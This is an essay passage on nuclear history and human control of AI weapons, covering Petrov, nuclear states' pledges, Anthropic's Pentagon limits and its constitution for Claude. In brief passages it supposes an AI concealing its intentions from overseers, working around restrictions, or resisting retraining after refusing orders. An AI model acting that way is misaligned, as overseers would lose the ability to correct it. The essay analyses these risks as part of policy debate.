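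A critic could reasonably answer a16z's question about who else deserves the power by pointing to Congress, which is also part of the elected government. Congress could put limits into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite as it can its own directive. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is true, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's limits, and it would give up no more under a law that set the same limits. The law would also bind every supplier and the next secretary of war. Until there is one, a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute, because the department can buy from a competitor the same evening.

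Anthropic also remains responsible for much of what its limits allow. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would apparently not cover a program like Lavender, because an officer approves each strike. If the Pentagon used Claude to compile a similar list of targets and officers approved each name in 20 seconds, the contract would allow the strikes, and Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the result.

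## Does the history of the atomic bomb support human control over more capable AI?

One of the two limits that Anthropic kept would have required a person to take part whenever the Pentagon used Claude to kill. Many people want a similar rule for all armed forces, and some want one for AI in general. When they appeal to the atomic bomb, they usually argue that killing on that scale needs a person who can answer for it, that people can doubt and refuse, or that governments use what they have built unless somebody limits it first.

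### Somebody to answer for it

The argument from stakes runs as follows:

1. A nuclear attack can kill hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody can undo it.
2. A decision like that should belong to somebody who can answer for it.
3. A person can answer for a decision, and a machine cannot.
4. So a person should make the decision.

The second premise supports the argument less than it seems to. A president who started a large nuclear war might leave no court to try him or voters to remove him. The prospect of being held accountable for an attack could still make a leader more careful beforehand, but Truman was never likely to be held accountable for the atomic bombings.

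High stakes can also be a reason to prefer an automatic system. If a human-run system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each year and an automatic one had a 1 in 10,000 chance, most people would be safer with the automatic one, even though nobody could hold it responsible for a mistake. The best objection is that nobody could know the second figure. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that there is very little data on which to train or test AI for nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. The case for leaving the decision to a human therefore rests at least as much on our inability to check the automatic system as on the need to hold somebody responsible.

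Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states accept the conclusion, at least in the statements collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) |
| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (2022) |
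| France | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022, jointly with the US and UK) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026, unofficial translation) |
| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, jointly with the US) |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) |
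| Pakistan | It supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it |

India repeated its position in October, when Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told a United Nations committee that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

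The Chinese and Indian promises cover only the decision itself, whereas the American and French ones also cover the information behind it. Suppose a president ordered an attack because software wrongly showed 200 missiles on their way. This would not break a promise about the decision alone, because a human would have made it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. The European Leadership Network suggests that, at a minimum, leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

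The United States also makes a weaker commitment on conventional weapons than on nuclear ones. According to SIPRI (2026), it affirms "human control" over nuclear decisions but prefers "human judgement" for conventional force. This roughly fits the argument from stakes, although it leaves drones and target lists under the weaker standard.

Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept a rule written by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). All nine nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained. RSIS reports that Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored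 AI's possible benefits for these systems, while Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Their votes do not strictly contradict their promises, because the resolution covered whole systems and not just the decision to launch. But those systems gather warnings and carry orders, and a mistake in them could start a war that no human wanted.

Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. According to an article for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would do so under a standing order. The article also says that Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system designed to pass launch authority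 down the ranks if an attack cuts off the leadership.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The argument from hesitation depends on what people do when an alarm or an order is wrong:

1. Some alarms and orders that would lead to mass killing are mistaken.
2. A person who has to act on one may doubt it and refuse.
3. A machine would act on it.
4. So there should be a person between the alarm and the attack.

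The best-known evidence is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. A siren sounded, and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning highly reliable. It then reported more launches from the United States, five in all.

Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. He told his commanders that the alarm was false (Korducki, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025). He later told a reporter, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000).

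He was right. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite had lined up in a way the system's designers had not expected.

According to the usual account, which the Arms Control Association repeats from Petrov himself, he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But the system had already alerted the general staff, so he probably could not have kept it from them, and his contribution was to tell them not to believe it.

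It is also doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch, false alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and would have fired after seeing evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig was less sure in 2000, when he and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements at the time were unclear. His later account is more detailed, but nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

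If Podvig is right, procedure protected the world at least as much as one man's doubts did. An American false alarm in 1979 supports the same view. A training tape made military computers show a massive Soviet attack, reportedly with 2,200 missiles. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, leaders found the mistake only when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. They needed a second source of information, and the rules required them to consult it. If AI had combined all the data into one summary, they might have had nothing independent to check.

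An officer on a Soviet submarine provides a better example of refusal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships forced the submarine to dive, and its captain became convinced that war had begun. According to an article in the National Security Archive's collection, three officers had to agree before the crew could fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them refused. Unlike Petrov, he had the power to stop the attack, because a rule required his consent.

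The third premise is weaker than it was in 1983. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into the software: ignore any attack of fewer than 100 missiles that radar has not confirmed. Nobody had thought to, and Petrov was useful because he knew things about war that the designers had left out. But a modern language model can also draw on a good deal of information about war. In one of Payne's simulated crises, Claude pointed out that the intelligence about an imminent attack was only moderately reliable and held back. This shows that humans aren't the only ones who can express doubt, but it is not a good reason to give a model Petrov's job, since the same model can answer differently when asked the same question twice.

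Investigators looked into Petrov's conduct after the false alarm, and he believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat for hardware the government had rushed into service. An organisation that punishes an officer for correctly identifying a false alarm will probably discourage its officers from hesitating at the next one.

### Killing without anger

People do not always hesitate to kill, and the way an organisation arranges killing can make hesitation less likely. Renic and Schwarz argue this in *Crimes of Dispassion*, mainly against people like Arkin, who expect a calm machine to be more humane. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was systematic. Organisations sorted people into categories and killed them methodically, and many participants did not need to be angry with anybody.

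Renic and Schwarz describe two effects on the killers. They come to see their victims as worth less because they meet them as items to process, and they lose the sense that they are making a moral choice themselves. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to reproduce both effects and sometimes make them worse.

This fits the planning of 1945 quite well. The members of the Target Committee were not angry when they noted that the hills around Hiroshima might focus the blast. When Truman halted the atomic bombing, he spoke of the children it had killed. Emotion can restrain people as well as provoke them, and a machine that felt no anger would also lack whatever troubled Truman.

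But the same history should worry anyone who relies on people to hesitate. If methodical work can wear away a person's moral sense, keeping a person in a methodical system guarantees very little. Renic and Schwarz help to explain why it may not matter that the officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is human.

### Limits before use

The argument from momentum is about timing:

1. Governments tend to use the weapons they have built.
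2. Once many governments have a weapon and rely on it, they resist limits on it.
3. So rules requiring human control must come before the weapons spread.

Schallenberg made this argument when he spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment". *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article by a reporter who was in Vienna, quotes him as going on to say that it was time to agree on rules "to assure human control". The reporter adds that the first such moment left the world with weapons it seems unlikely ever to get rid of.

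The 1945 record supports the first premise. If Bernstein is right, Truman never questioned the plan to use the bomb, and the order of 25 July made the timing of the deaths depend partly on the production schedule.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Soviet arsenal alone grew to tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands on alert. Yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the momentum toward using the bomb that year seems to have depended on the circumstances: a war was under way, the enemy could not reply in kind, and no law or custom forbade the weapon. AI-enabled weapons are in a similar position now. Armies are fighting with them, and an army that uses a cheap drone does not risk anything comparable to nuclear retaliation.

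The second premise is also too pessimistic. Most limits on nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, and most countries gave up anti-personnel mines after decades of using them. Limits can come late, but usually only after people have suffered. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, make this point about nuclear weapons and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. The argument is therefore a strong reason to act early, but it doesn't show that this is the last chance.

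The diplomats in Geneva have not acted early. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, described the outcome of their November conference as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

### People were in control in 1945

All of these arguments face the same difficulty. Everything that supporters of human control now ask for was present in some form in 1945, and people still destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed many of their residents. People had complete control of the atomic bombs. A president could answer for the attack, and he later said that he had had to decide. Some people hesitated, including Bard and Szilard, and the Chicago scientists asked for international limits before the first use.

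The objection can go further. The bombs fell because the people in control wanted to use them, not because control broke down. Someone who knew only this history might conclude that humans should not have such weapons, and that it would be safer to give them to something with more scruples.

Human control is clearly not sufficient to prevent attacks, then, but it could still be necessary. Cars need brakes even though a man can drive a car with excellent brakes into a crowd. But brakes are worth having because they often stop cars, so supporters of human control need some evidence that it stops attacks.

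Supporters of human control can reply that it leaves room for refusal, review and later correction. The record of 1945 is mixed. Nobody in the chain of command refused. On review, Stimson spared Kyoto, but Nagasaki took its place as a target. Truman stopped the atomic bombing on 10 August. His order probably saved tens of thousands of lives in whichever city was next, but it came after two cities had been destroyed.

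Leaders also need time between attacks to correct a decision. Truman had days to do so. In 1983, the new satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning, and radar alone gave them about 15. In a war fought at that speed, a leader who regretted his first decision might not have time to make another.

The change made on 10 August offers a more useful lesson. Before then, people controlled the bombs, but the order in force allowed the next attack without a new decision. Afterwards, nobody could drop another bomb without the president's express authority. Both arrangements were forms of human control, but only the second required a new decision from someone who by then knew what the bomb did to a city.

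It matters who holds control and what rules bind them. The submarine officer could stop the torpedo launch because the rules required three people to agree. On Podvig's account, Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before firing, which protected them against false alarms like the one caused by sunlight on clouds. Today an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The United States could therefore keep its promise to have a human in the loop even if a badly informed president, acting alone, did roughly what Truman did.

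Rules like these can fail too. Israel's high command raised its casualty threshold within hours of the 7 October attack, and a government that feared for its survival could drop a three-person rule just as quickly. Still, having to abolish a rule before attacking gives a leader another chance to think and other people another chance to object.

### From bombs to machines that act

Klyman and Piliero list some of the people who have applied these ideas to AI in general. Leading scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, António Guterres proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested one like the US nuclear plant regulator.

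Governments have also begun to borrow the nuclear language. After Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese account said that "AI must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares this with the two countries' 2024 nuclear statement. After the two men met again in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

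Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed more definite rules that build on the 2024 statement, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He wants red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the US and Chinese governments could use the same words for very different degrees of machine independence. The loose wording of the existing nuclear promises suggests he is right to worry about this.

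The argument from stakes is the easiest to extend to general AI. If an AI system could cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear attack, the reasons for wanting an accountable person would be much the same. But "control" means something different for AI. Controlling a bomb means deciding whether anybody sets it off, while controlling an AI system also means guarding against a system that might choose its own targets or conceal its intentions from the people overseeing it. According to the article for the Modern War Institute, nuclear security is mostly a matter of controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people who made it.

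During the Cold War, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. Klyman and Piliero say that it also shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote the view of Jason Matheny, a former American official, that rivals need to find the equivalent for AI. This is a sensible aim, because a safety device on your enemy's weapon protects you as well. But a capable AI system, unlike a bomb, might look for a way around any restriction that stood between it and its goal.

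A lock of this kind would not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima either, since Truman's forces had his authority and would have had the code. Nuclear history offers many methods for keeping weapons from unauthorized people, far fewer for restraining authorized people, and almost none for restraining a weapon that makes its own plans. Learning whether people can keep control of very capable AI will require studying AI, because atomic bombs could not make plans.

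### Obedience and refusal

A perfectly obedient AI would solve the control problem in one sense, but it would also replace people who might refuse orders. A ruler who wants to massacre a minority has always needed soldiers to shoot, clerks to draw up lists and drivers to move the victims. Some of them may refuse, desert or warn somebody. If machines do this work and always obey, the only remaining check is the ruler's own conscience.

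Anthropic addresses this in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of them and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

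A machine can coherently refuse orders and still accept human control. A conscientious objector who puts down his rifle has refused an order, but he hasn't seized control of the army, as he would if he locked the armoury and threatened to shoot anyone who came near. A machine that only refuses leaves people free to do the task themselves or to switch the machine off.

A ruler who owns an AI model that refuses an order can retrain it to comply and give the order again. The refusal is useful because it causes a delay and perhaps warns others, but it is not a lasting barrier. The more the model resisted retraining, the stronger the barrier would be, but the harder it would be for even good owners to correct the model when it was wrong.

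Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a group of people, because the copies would tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose an unlawful attack needs twelve people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 46 per cent. For twelve copies of a model with the same 5 per cent chance, it might be little more than 5 per cent. The 46 per cent figure is too high for real people, whose refusals are not independent either, because they share the same training, commanders and war.

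One reasonable compromise would be to require a person to authorise any use of force, but let the machine refuse to carry it out. If either objected to bombing a city, the attack would not happen. Wrongly refusing to attack is usually less harmful than wrongly attacking, but not always. A ship's crew could die if its missile defence refused to fire, so the right to refuse makes more sense for attacks on cities than for shooting down missiles.

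The compromise also gives some power to whoever trains the machine. A company that trained its model never to bomb a population centre would have installed something close to the kill switch in a16z's story about McBombalds. That is a good reason for governments to set such refusals by law and in public, and for armies to know about them beforehand, but it doesn't justify building machines that refuse nothing.

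### Where AI differs from the bomb

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a fairly clear line between peaceful use and weapons work. AI has no such line, because the system that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

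AI is also much easier to copy. Moving a reactor across a border attracts attention, but anyone can download an openly released model, and removing its safeguards costs little. Governments also have no monopoly on building models. In 2023 they built two notable ones, while companies built 51. Advanced chips are the main bottleneck, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so restrictions on chips may slow the development of new models, but they do little to control models that are already public.

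These facts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop AI from spreading the way governments tried to stop the bomb. They are less of a problem for human control, which governs how people use a technology rather than who has it. Klyman and Piliero recommend rules of this kind, and one of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but let both navies keep their ships.

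The harder problem is verifying that a government is keeping its word. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute article argues that an equivalent is unlikely for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Human control is even harder to observe from outside. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

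AI-enabled weapons also differ from atomic bombs in precision. An atomic bomb dropped on a city kills everyone nearby, while an AI-guided drone may hit a single car. This difference weakens the argument from stakes for most of the AI-enabled weapons that armies use now, but it may strengthen the argument from momentum. Hiroshima shocked people because the destruction was sudden and visible. If an army kills the same number of people in thousands of small, separately approved strikes, there may never be a comparable moment when the public demands a limit.

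### The bomb as a reason to build lethal AI

*Stark Lessons from the 75th Anniversary of the Atomic Bomb* (Marks, 2020) draws the opposite lesson from Hiroshima, arguing that the bomb ended the war and that the United States must therefore keep developing lethal AI. Marks, an American engineer who also wrote *The Case for Killer Robots*, had an uncle who was due to parachute into Japan with 24 pounds of explosives strapped to each leg. The war ended first, and the uncle went home to West Virginia, drove a bus and raised three children.

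The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The atomic bomb ended the war with Japan and saved many lives.
2. Advanced weapons win wars and make enemies think twice about starting them.
3. America's rivals are working hard on military AI.
4. So the United States must develop lethal AI too.

The first premise, like Stimson's argument, depends on what the alternative to the bombings was. Marks cites the historian Philip Jenkins's estimate that about ten million people would have died without the bomb. The rest of the evidence supports a far lower number, even counting deaths in occupied Asia at Newman's rate, unless the war had continued for years.

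His better point is about who gets a weapon first. If Germany had built the bomb before anyone else, the result could have been horrifying, and this fear led Szilard to start his work. The fear justified building a bomb, but it had gone by the time the Americans chose Japanese cities as targets. A country can have good reason to develop a weapon that it would be wrong to use in the way its generals propose.

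The same distinction lets someone accept most of Marks's argument along with human control. He gives a reason to build lethal AI, but no reason to take people out of the decision to use it. A race could make it hard to build such weapons and keep human control, because each side might remove its officers to keep up with the other side's faster machines. But Marks relies on weapons that give "pause to otherwise aggressive adversaries", which requires adversaries who can back down. A frightened leader can do that, but the models in Payne's games usually did not, so a country that hopes to deter its enemies should want humans to make the decisions on the other side as well.
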